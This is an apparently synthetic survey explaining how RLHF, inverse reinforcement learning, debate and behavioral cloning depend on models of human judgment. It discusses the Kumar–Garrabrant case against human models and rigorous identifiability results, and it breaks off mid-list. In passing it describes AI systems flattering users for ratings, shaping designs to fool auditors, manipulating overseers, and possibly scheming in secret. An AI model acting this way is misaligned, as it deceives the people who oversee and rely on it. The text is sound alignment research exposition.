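# Models of human judgment in reward learning, RLHF and debate

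## What a model of human judgment is, and how to tell whether a method needs one

A model of human judgment, or human model for short, is any assumption, component or learned representation that links what people do, say or approve of to what they want or to what is true. Most methods for training AI to do what people want contain one. Developers can rarely write down what they want in a form that a machine can optimize, so they train on evidence of it, such as a person's driving, a choice between two answers, or a verdict on who won an argument. This evidence is useless without a link between the behavior and what the person wants.

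### Rewards, policies and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a number for each result, and changes to get higher numbers in future. The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers, and the policy is the system's own rule for choosing actions or answers. For a board game, designers can write a simple reward function that gives one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody has such a simple rule for a good summary or considerate driving, so developers use demonstrations, which are records of a person doing the task, or comparisons, in which people look at two or more attempts and pick the best. A rater is someone developers pay or ask to compare or score attempts.

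Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train on comparisons. Developers use it on large language models, which first learn to continue text from an enormous body of writing. It is part of what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training, which covers everything after that first stage. Raters see a question with two answers from the model and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and its output serves as the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF into reward modeling and fine-tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that RLHF "replaces hand-written reward functions with learned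 preference models". According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), most language model development now uses reward models for supervision.

A little mathematics shows how much then hangs on the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, who applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), charged the policy a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Write ρ(y|x) for the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, r(x,y) for the reward model's score, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The best attainable policy is then

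π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / λ )

so each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 0.3. With λ at 0.1, the value the team used for news summaries, that answer becomes e³, or about twenty, times more likely relative to the others than a correct score would have made it. Real training runs can stop well short of this optimum, but they move toward it.

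### Written in, learned, or picked up unasked

Some human models are explicit, meaning that the designers write them down, usually as a formula for how people choose. For example, the designers of a navigation app might assume that a driver who takes the coast road over a faster motorway must value the view more than the minutes lost. The app will then draw the wrong conclusion about a driver who missed the motorway exit. Researchers often use a less strict formula, Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always.

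A learned human model is a component trained on human data to predict human behavior or judgments. The standard example is the reward model in RLHF, which learns what raters like only from their choices. Developers usually build in an explicit human model as well, commonly the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' hidden scores.

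An emergent human model is knowledge of people or judges that a system acquires in training without anyone specifying it. For example, a homework tutor trained on students' star ratings may end up agreeing with whatever a student already believes, because agreement earned stars, even though no one wrote code about beliefs or flattery.

### What people want and how they judge it

The phrase "human models" comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay that Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in early 2019. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) summarized its thesis as a call for safety researchers to begin prioritizing approaches that work well without such models. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences from the procedures people use to evaluate them. Actual preferences are what people want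 upon reflection, though they may not have full access to them. The procedures are stand-ins, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and time. Kumar and Garrabrant say that human models capture the procedures, and give the example of a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval of descriptions of outcomes.

A model of human judgment can be wrong because it mispredicts a person's verdict or because the verdict itself doesn't reflect what the person wanted. More data helps only with misprediction.

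Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human labels to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the text, 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news. Raters also preferred a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences, choosing it over the human summaries 97 percent of the time on Reddit and 89 percent on news. These preferences were partly reasonable, because the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and never mentioned copying, and copied sentences tend to be true. The team judged 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 of its news summaries accurate. Accuracy alone did not explain why raters preferred them to the human references,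 though. The team suspected that raters checked mainly for copying because that check is quick, and wrote of a "mismatch" between the quality they had wanted and the quality that raters evaluated. Despite this mismatch, the reward model may well have predicted the raters' judgments accurately.

Kumar and Garrabrant list five research programs whose basic setup includes human modeling:

- iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a system to imitate a person who has AI helpers;
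- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, the person or AI model that decides who won;
- recursive reward modeling, in which AI helpers assist the people who do the rating;
- cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system starts out uncertain of its reward function and learns it from a person who knows it;
- value learning, a broad label for inferring what people care about.

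They add that some technical results from these programs might carry over to a setting without human modeling if a "purely algorithmic, independent system" replaced the human source of feedback, but they do not work out which.

### The case against human models, and the reply

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design a city's mass transit, test the design on fake city data, and like the results. If the AI has no model of human approval, the good results are decent evidence that the design is good. If it has such a model, it may have shaped the design partly to please the auditors. As an invented example, suppose half of all designs are good, and auditors approve 95 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good about 90 percent of the time. If the AI learns to make bad designs pleasing, so that equally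 careful auditors approve 80 percent of them, the figure drops to 54 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject and debug every design that looks bad will slowly select for designs that fool them. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, not at every step of training.

They also worry that a programming error in a system with a detailed model of human preferences can make it pursue what people most dislike, whereas an error in a system that only solves puzzles just makes it bad at puzzles. Their toy example was a flipped plus or minus sign. Later the same year, Ziegler and colleagues reported this bug, which reversed the sign of the learned reward, and training produced what they called "maximally bad output". Manipulation is a related danger, since a good psychological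 model of people helps a system find the mistakes its overseers are likely to make.

Rohin Shah, also a DeepMind researcher, accepted much of this reasoning but rejected the conclusion. His first objection was that avoiding human models would make systems less useful. Each bit of information about the desired behavior halves the set of behaviors a system might have, and the most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system with that much information about what people want already understands people well. Safety techniques that do without human models, such as penalties for large side effects, supply few bits, and Shah argued that they seem not to need human models only because their proponents argue for safety and leave usefulness aside. Avoiding human models would then help only if developers could do without the most useful systems, for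 instance under strong global coordination or with one developer far ahead of the rest.

In 2021, Shah and Garrabrant discussed how human oversight affects how much a system models people. Feedback on results alone, such as whether a bridge stood, need not reveal much about people. Feedback on how the system reasoned lets overseers object to bad reasoning behind a good result, but it also carries a lot of information about the overseers, which the system will learn. A strict ban on human models would therefore also prevent people from overseeing the reasoning. Shah at first thought that the task determines how much a system models people, whatever the source of the feedback, with physics requiring little modeling and marketing a lot. He came to accept that feedback on reasoning increases this modeling, at least for tasks like physics.

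Garrabrant's worry had also become more specific since the essay. He thought inspectors might one day be able to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. Both men expected attempts to avoid human models to fail. Garrabrant still wanted work on them because their risks differ in kind from those of using human models, and he suspected that the two men disagreed mainly about how well people will be able to look inside such systems. The disagreement still seems to depend on that question. Developers have meanwhile done what Shah expected, building language models that learn from human writing and then from human ratings, so the choice now is mostly about particular methods and the human models in them.

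### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

If methods keep using models of human judgment, those models can be no better than the judgments they are built from. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that human judgments enter at every stage of training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. It names five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened otherwise), and verification limited by expertise.

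Psychologists have studied biases in human judgment for decades. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions context effects, in which an irrelevant third option changes a person's preference between two others, and satisficing, in which people stop looking once something seems good enough. Ziegler's raters, if they did check mainly for copying, were satisficing. Averaging over more raters cancels their individual errors but leaves any bias they share, which is why AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, concentrates on systematic error. As an example of the limits of expertise, the agenda describes raters who judge computer code by reading it and cannot tell whether it will run.

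AISI assumes for these problems that every output has a true quality that someone could in theory know. This assumption suits code but fits contested values much less well, since two careful raters may disagree without either being wrong. Another AISI paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), finds a similar assumption in the main proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, namely that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each small piece of a large problem. Some pieces can't be judged this way, and one of the paper's examples is how much a given experiment bears on whether an AI system is secretly scheming, a question on which experts may disagree. Breaking up a problem still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper doesn't settle how often that is true.

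### The removal test

Because human models have these drawbacks, it helps to know which methods could do without theirs. The removal test is to delete the human model, or replace it with something else, and see whether the method still has a determined answer, a training signal and its original purpose.

Without an assumption about how people's behavior relates to what they want, the data fit too many conclusions. For example, if someone walks past a café without going in, and we assume that people generally go where they want to go, we can conclude that this person did not want coffee. Without that assumption, the person might instead have wanted coffee but been late, forgotten, or mistaken the café for a bank, and we could not tell which explanation is right no matter how long we watched.

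Without a training signal, a system has nothing to learn from. If we remove the reward model from RLHF without replacing it, every answer gets the same score. The exponential factor in the formula above is then the same for all answers, so the best policy is the original language model.

A method can also still run without human judgment but no longer serve its purpose. In their conversation, Shah observed that developers could run amplification or debate with an automatic reward function based only on results. He agreed that this would largely defeat the purpose, and compared that version of debate to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Two systems would still compete, but nobody would judge their arguments, which is the reason for having a debate.

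Deleting and replacing can give different results, so the choice of replacement matters. Garrabrant suggested that amplification, done properly, should work almost as well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the people. If he is right, the method needs a competent and cooperative judge, and whether that judge is human matters only when the question is about human affairs.

A method may also still contain a human model after a component is removed. Some newer methods, which Lambert groups as direct alignment algorithms, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' comparisons. This removes a learned human model, but the method still needs a rule for turning a rater's choice into a change in the policy, and that rule is an explicit human model.

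Emergent human models are the hardest to test because they aren't a separate component, so the only way to remove one is to change what the system trains on. Kumar and Garrabrant thought a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to form human models "by default" than one trained on human text and video. They still expected some information about humans to leak in. For example, a puzzle contains traces of the person who wrote it, and a specification for a transit system has to include something about its passengers.

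## Inferring goals from behavior: inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption of rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behavior, usually a person's demonstrations, and searches for the reward function that best explains it. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches instead for behavior that scores well on a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. Its model of the person is an explicit formula for how someone with a given reward function would act.

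A system could copy the demonstrations instead, but copying gives little guidance in situations the demonstrator never faced. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a branch of economics that independently developed nearly the same mathematics. One of its examples is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and rarely changed the rate, so past behavior alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish car owners wanted and used this to compute how they would respond to tax rates the country had never tried. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

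### Three models of a demonstrator

An IRL problem begins with a description of the person's situation that leaves out only what the person wants. The description lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the person, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. It also includes a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

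The designers then choose a behavioral model, a formula that predicts behavior from any candidate reward function. The algorithm starts with one candidate, works out how a person with that reward function would act, compares this with the demonstrations, and adjusts the candidate until the fit stops improving. This takes a lot of computation because the algorithm must solve a planning problem for each new candidate. Developers can then train a system on the resulting reward function.

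Write Q*(s,a) for the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three behavioral models as the most common. Optimality is the assumption that the person takes only the best actions:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s,a) = max_b Q*(s,b)

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

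π(a|s) ∝ exp( β · Q*(s,a) )

The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person approaches perfection. Maximal causal entropy, the third model, assumes a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

π maximizes E[ Σ_t γ^t · ( r(s_t,a_t) + α · H(π(s_t)) ) ]

H is entropy, which is highest when the person chooses evenly among the available actions, and α is the weight of the bonus. For a single choice with no later consequences, this model gives the same probabilities as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/α. Over longer tasks the two differ, because a Boltzmann-rational person plans as if all their future choices will be perfect, even though they won't be. A person who maximizes causal entropy also values states with many options, so they may often take an action that earns less reward.

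### A doughnut and a salad

Suppose someone picks a doughnut over a salad 7 times in 10, and nothing else depends on the choice. If we assume the person always chooses optimally, they must like both equally, since they sometimes pick each. The inferred difference in reward is then zero, as it would be for any split that included both. If they had picked the doughnut every time, we would learn only that they like it at least as much as the salad, not how much more.

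Boltzmann rationality gives a number. The ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of β times the gap, so

0.7 / 0.3 = exp( β · gap ), and gap = ln(7/3) / β

With β = 1, the doughnut's reward is higher by 0.85. The size of this gap can be measured only because the person chooses inconsistently, which is why *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly deterministic experts from its analysis. The gap also depends on the chosen β, and with β = 2 the same lunches give a gap of 0.42. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the predicted choices, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that researchers need a further restriction to get a single answer, such as fixing the reward of one reference action. These ambiguities are mostly harmless, because rescaling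 or shifting every reward preserves the person's order of preference.

Now suppose that the person prefers salad, but the smell of the doughnuts adds 1.5 to their pull at the moment of choice. The pull must still equal 0.85 to produce 7 doughnuts in 10, so the real gap is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, in favor of salad. Both accounts predict the same lunches, so observing more lunches would not show which is right. But a system that used the first account would order more doughnuts, while one that used the second might move them out of sight.

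Economists often explain the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust describe a tradition in which the person always chooses well, but based on facts the observer can't see. On that view the three salads weren't mistakes, and perhaps the person had eaten a large breakfast on those days. Both explanations give the same formula, so the data can't be used to tell them apart either.

### Any reward can explain any behavior

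Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the doughnut problem is. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p, given R, produces exactly the behavior we see. They assume the observer knows the person's policy perfectly and can predict every action, so a lack of data can't explain the problem.

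If we assume nothing about how a person plans, every reward function fits their behavior. For any reward function R, we can define a planner that ignores R and always outputs what the person actually does. Watching someone in enough different environments reduces the ordinary ambiguity in IRL, but not this kind.

The obvious reply is that a planner which ignores what it is given is absurd, and that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity does not help. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Three absurd pairs are almost that simple. For someone who always takes the doughnut, they are:

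- a planner that always takes the doughnut whatever the reward function, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does;
- a planner that always minimizes immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person in fact does.

Each needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behavior. A sensible pair needs far more code because it must describe how the person's biases work. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A sensible pair would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

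A fourth rival reverses both parts of the sensible pair. The planner pursues the opposite of its reward function, and the reward function has its sign flipped, so the behavior is the same. This pair is as complicated as the sensible one, so no simplicity test can rule it out. It implies that a man who exercises to be healthy actually wants to be unhealthy and systematically acts against that goal. A system that reached this conclusion and tried to help him would work to make him ill.

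The proof that any reward fits the behavior is complete. Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could give the true pair the shortest program. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they point out that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the original problem.

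People nonetheless work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. An example would be that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean a person wanted to fail. They compare the need for such assumptions to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. They hope that, given a few of these assumptions, an algorithm could infer the rest from data.

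Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves room for learning what people want from their behavior plus some modest assumptions, but it is less clear whose assumptions to use, and the choice is partly a judgment about values. They cite one study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behavior, and another in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

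### Which errors do the standard models survive?

Boltzmann rationality is itself a normative assumption, and a false one, since people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Skalse and Abate (2023) determined exactly how far people can depart from it before an observer with unlimited data infers the wrong reward function. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one, and their looser standard requires only that the two agree on which policies are best.

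| Behavioral model | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None; the ranking is out of reach even without errors | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β | Any error, provided that the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong α | A wrong α, and some others with no simple description |

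Boltzmann rationality does best under the looser standard. It still works if people deviate from the formula in almost any way, provided that in every situation they take the best action most often. It can therefore handle occasional errors, but not a bias strong enough to make the wrong choice the usual one, like the tempted doughnut eater's. All of these results assume that the designers have the dynamics and the discount rate exactly right.

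Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows how much that last assumption matters. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. It proves that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee that the inferred reward function is closer than 0.5 to the true one. Two reward functions that far apart are nearly unrelated. A wrong belief about the dynamics has the same effect.

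A tiny error in γ can do this. Suppose every place on a map has a "height", and each time a person moves they receive γ times the height of the new place, minus the height of the old one. Over a whole journey these payments cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so they don't affect how anyone should act, and an observer can't tell whether a reward function includes them. But they cancel only if γ is exactly right. If the designers assume 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, a place with a height of 1,000 keeps a spurious bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for each arrival, which could outweigh everything the person really cares about.

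Skalse and Abate also proved that with any continuous behavioral model, such as Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behavior can produce a very large change in the inferred reward function. For example, if one person takes the doughnut 50.5 percent of the time and another takes it 49.5 percent of the time, they behave almost identically, but the inferred reward gaps are 0.02 and −0.02, which are opposite preferences. People this close to indifferent lose little either way, but Skalse and Abate's distance measure counts the two as opposites because it ignores the size of rewards.

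These worst-case results show what can't be guaranteed, not that a typical application will go wrong. An algorithm that prefers small, simple reward functions is unlikely to produce one that includes a place with a height of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded. They still call their results a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want.

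### Making the model of the person better

One response is to build people's real biases into the formula. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) does this by changing the step that a perfect planner repeats to work out the value of each state. Different changes produce simulated people who are optimistic or pessimistic about the odds, who look only a few steps ahead, or who weigh losses more heavily than gains. The paper uses simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so inferences about it could not be checked.

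A learner could often infer the preferences of biased people more accurately than those of rational people, provided it had the right model of the bias. In tests on small random worlds, every kind of irrationality tested except loss aversion had some setting at which the learner did better than it did with perfect rationality. A driving simulation shows why. The learner watched a car merge into traffic and had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Its score was the log loss, a penalty for giving the truth a low probability, and guessing scores ln 4, or 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing whatever their preferences, so the learner scored 1.38, barely better than guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.69, because those who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road.

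The same bias does harm when the learner doesn't know about it. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This result looks more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorems, probably because the learner in the random worlds chose among only 64 candidate reward functions, which left little room for extreme ones.

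A smaller fix is to set β carefully. With unlimited data, as Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes, a wrong β only rescales the reward function, and their table lists the error as harmless. With little data, β determines how strongly the learner updates on each choice. Suppose a learner is undecided between two hypotheses, that the person prefers doughnuts by 1 or salad by 1, and then sees the person choose one doughnut. With β = 1 the odds shift to 2.7 to 1 in favor of doughnuts. With β = 5 they shift to 148 to 1, even though the choice may have been a slip. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage reward learning, and that fitting β to real data helps even when people have systematic biases. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found it safer to guess β slightly too low than too high.

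Some researchers now use more than one β. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, high for the features a demonstrator was attending to and low for the others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to comparison data.

### Learning the biases from data

Designers who add biases by hand have to know which biases a person has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would say that the student misjudged the time. But a system that instead assumes people overvalue immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the paper so that the student can enjoy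 writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, using a neural network whose structure imitates planning. They still needed assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person who minimizes the reversed reward function also plans consistently. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the true reward function is known for some of the tasks.

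Learning the planner gave better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less exactly than a standard algorithm, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the biases. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a middle ground between learned and known biases.

Later work has reduced the technical difficulty. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer reward functions directly from behavior, using examples that pair the two. Their method came close to the best possible score on the benchmark that Shah and colleagues had used. It also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations, and in principle it can learn from gestures, which are not attempts to do the task. The method requires that people behave the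 same way when it is used as they did in the training data, and that someone supply the true reward functions for that data.

Experimenters can easily meet the requirement for true reward functions when they set the goal themselves, for instance by asking people to move a block to a marked spot. This is much harder when they study what people want from their own lives. Chan and colleagues raised this problem as a reason for using simulations. Experimenters who collect pairs of behavior and reward function from real people must have inferred the reward functions somehow. If they made wrong assumptions about people's biases, the data will contain errors that no amount of training will reveal.

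All of these methods assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same, but people learn as they go. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. Under the weaker of the two assumptions they compare, the viewer's average loss from not picking the best option shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then identify the viewer's favorite genre, but can't guarantee anything about how much the viewer likes the others. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers might find every genre equally good, or might dislike all the others.

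Under the stronger assumption, the viewer follows the Boltzmann formula, using their own estimates of how good each genre is, and these improve with experience. The observer can then count how often the viewer picks each genre and convert the frequencies into rewards with the same logarithm as in the doughnut example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a limit on the total error, and if the viewer learns fast enough, the average error per step shrinks as choices accumulate. They admit that the stronger assumption is unrealistic, because perfectly Boltzmann-rational people would need to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes in the right proportions.

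### The removal test

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without a behavioral model, inverse reinforcement learning cannot determine a reward function, even when the observer knows the person's behavior perfectly. The observer can still describe what the person does, which is enough for a system that only has to copy it.

The method still produces an answer if we use a different model of the person, but a wrong model can produce a wrong answer without any sign of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, under maximum entropy, the family to which maximal causal entropy belongs, some reward function explains any policy that gives every action some probability, and that this reward function need not be the person's own. So a good fit in one environment is no evidence that the model of the person is right. Watching the same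 person in several environments is a better check, since one reward function must then explain all of the behavior. A poor fit shows that something in the model is wrong, but not which part. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, showed that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the reward function ambiguous and that different environments help to narrow it down, though they too assume Boltzmann-rational choices.

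How much an error in the model of behavior matters depends on what IRL is used for. Skalse and Abate distinguish using it to reproduce skilled behavior from using it to learn what someone wants. A navigation service can recommend good routes even if it is wrong about why drivers avoid a certain hill, because people can check the routes. There is no such check on an inference about what someone wants overall. An error-free model is also unlikely, because a full account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology, as Skalse and Abate wrote in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

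IRL needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses, whether or not the demonstrator is human. Biologists who have used it to study animals, for example, need a model of how an animal chooses. Shah and colleagues and Schwarzer and colleagues learn a model of the demonstrator instead of using a formula for human bias, but their methods still rely on someone knowing what the demonstrators wanted in the training tasks, or on an assumption that the demonstrators were nearly optimal.

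## Copying demonstrations without inferring a goal: behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning trains a system to predict what a demonstrator would do next, and the system then acts on its own predictions. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, a family of methods for learning a task from recordings of someone doing it. Unlike IRL, it does not model why the demonstrator acted. An early example is ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned by copying human driving.

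Each recording supplies pairs of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. Developers look for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, on average over all the pairs:

π_BC = argmax_π E[ log π(a|s) ]

Behavioral cloning is ordinary supervised learning. A network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a photograph.

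### Language models as clones

The same objective trains language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a series of decisions. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. Learning to predict the next token is therefore a special case of behavioral cloning, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training, developers use the same objective on a much smaller set of questions with good answers, often written by experts.

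Behavioral cloning does not infer what a demonstrator wants. The doughnut eater from the previous section took the doughnut 7 times in 10, and a clone does the same, whether the person likes doughnuts or can't resist the smell. The learned policy is itself the model of the human, and it includes the person's mistakes without distinguishing them from other behavior. This matters a great deal for language models because people write things that are false. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" in training text. Its presence there is evidence that someone would write it, which is different from evidence that it is true.

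### Cloning compared with inferring a goal

IRL needs a formula for how the person chooses, and usually the dynamics and the discount rate too. Cloning needs none of these, but it does need a network that can represent the demonstrator's policy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees for both methods also depend on the learner seeing what the demonstrator saw. Suppose a driver brakes on hearing a siren, and the recordings contain only video. Nothing in the video explains the braking, so a clone may learn to brake occasionally for no reason.

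Behavioral cloning needs only recorded demonstrations. To test each candidate reward function, most IRL algorithms also need either a model of how the environment responds to actions or a way to try actions out in it. Some newer algorithms need neither, including the one in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025).

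Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has the advantage over cloning in unfamiliar situations, such as a new car tax in Denmark, if it infers the right reward function. Kang and colleagues explain that developers can then train a new policy on that function, while a clone can only repeat the old behavior. But if nothing changes, the clone may be enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, for people who choose as the maximum entropy model assumes, cloned choice probabilities show how much better one policy is than another by their own standards. The exact reward function matters only if the dynamics or discount rate change, or if someone wants to interpret the function itself.

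A perfect clone does as well as its demonstrator. A clone that always takes the demonstrator's most common action can do a little better, which removes occasional slips but not habitual errors. A system with the right reward function can do much better, since it can plan more carefully than the person did. Developers often combine copying with a known reward. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, first learned to copy moves from human games of Go and then improved by playing to win.

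In recent theoretical work, Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering a reward function. Their objective for IRL measures both how well the model fits the observed choices, which is all that cloning needs, and whether the values it assigns to actions are consistent with what happens afterward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that cloning and a standard form of maximum entropy IRL are equivalent given unlimited data, if the candidate policies match the candidate reward functions. Any cloned policy can be turned into a reward function that it maximizes, by setting

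r(s,a) = α · log π(a|s)

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus. With α = 1, the doughnut gets a reward of −0.36 and the salad −1.20, which gives the same gap of 0.85 as before. This reward function only restates the behavior, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does. So IRL adds something to cloning only when the designers restrict the candidate reward functions, for instance to those that depend on a few features of the situation.

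### Small slips and long tasks

If a clone slips on 2 percent of steps, its chance of getting through 50 steps without a slip is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. A slip can be harmless, but it may also put a car closer to the edge of the road than the human driver ever went, and the recordings contain no example of how to steer back from there. This makes further slips more likely, a problem researchers call compounding error.

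In the worst case, the clone never recovers and loses every step from the first slip onward. On average, it then loses about 19 of the 50 steps, compared with 1 if it recovers at once. Over 100 steps it loses about 57, so doubling the length of the task triples the loss. With rarer slips, doubling the length nearly quadruples it. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

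One remedy is to keep the demonstrator involved. The clone drives, the developers record the situations it reaches, and the human driver says what they would have done in each one. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, works this way. It helps most when a driver can easily correct a mistake, but it takes up a lot of the demonstrator's time, and many developers have only recordings of past demonstrations.

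### When recordings are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning from recordings is much better than the older analysis suggested. They proved that the number of demonstrations it needs does not grow with the length of the task, under these conditions:

- the demonstrator's policy is among those the network can represent;
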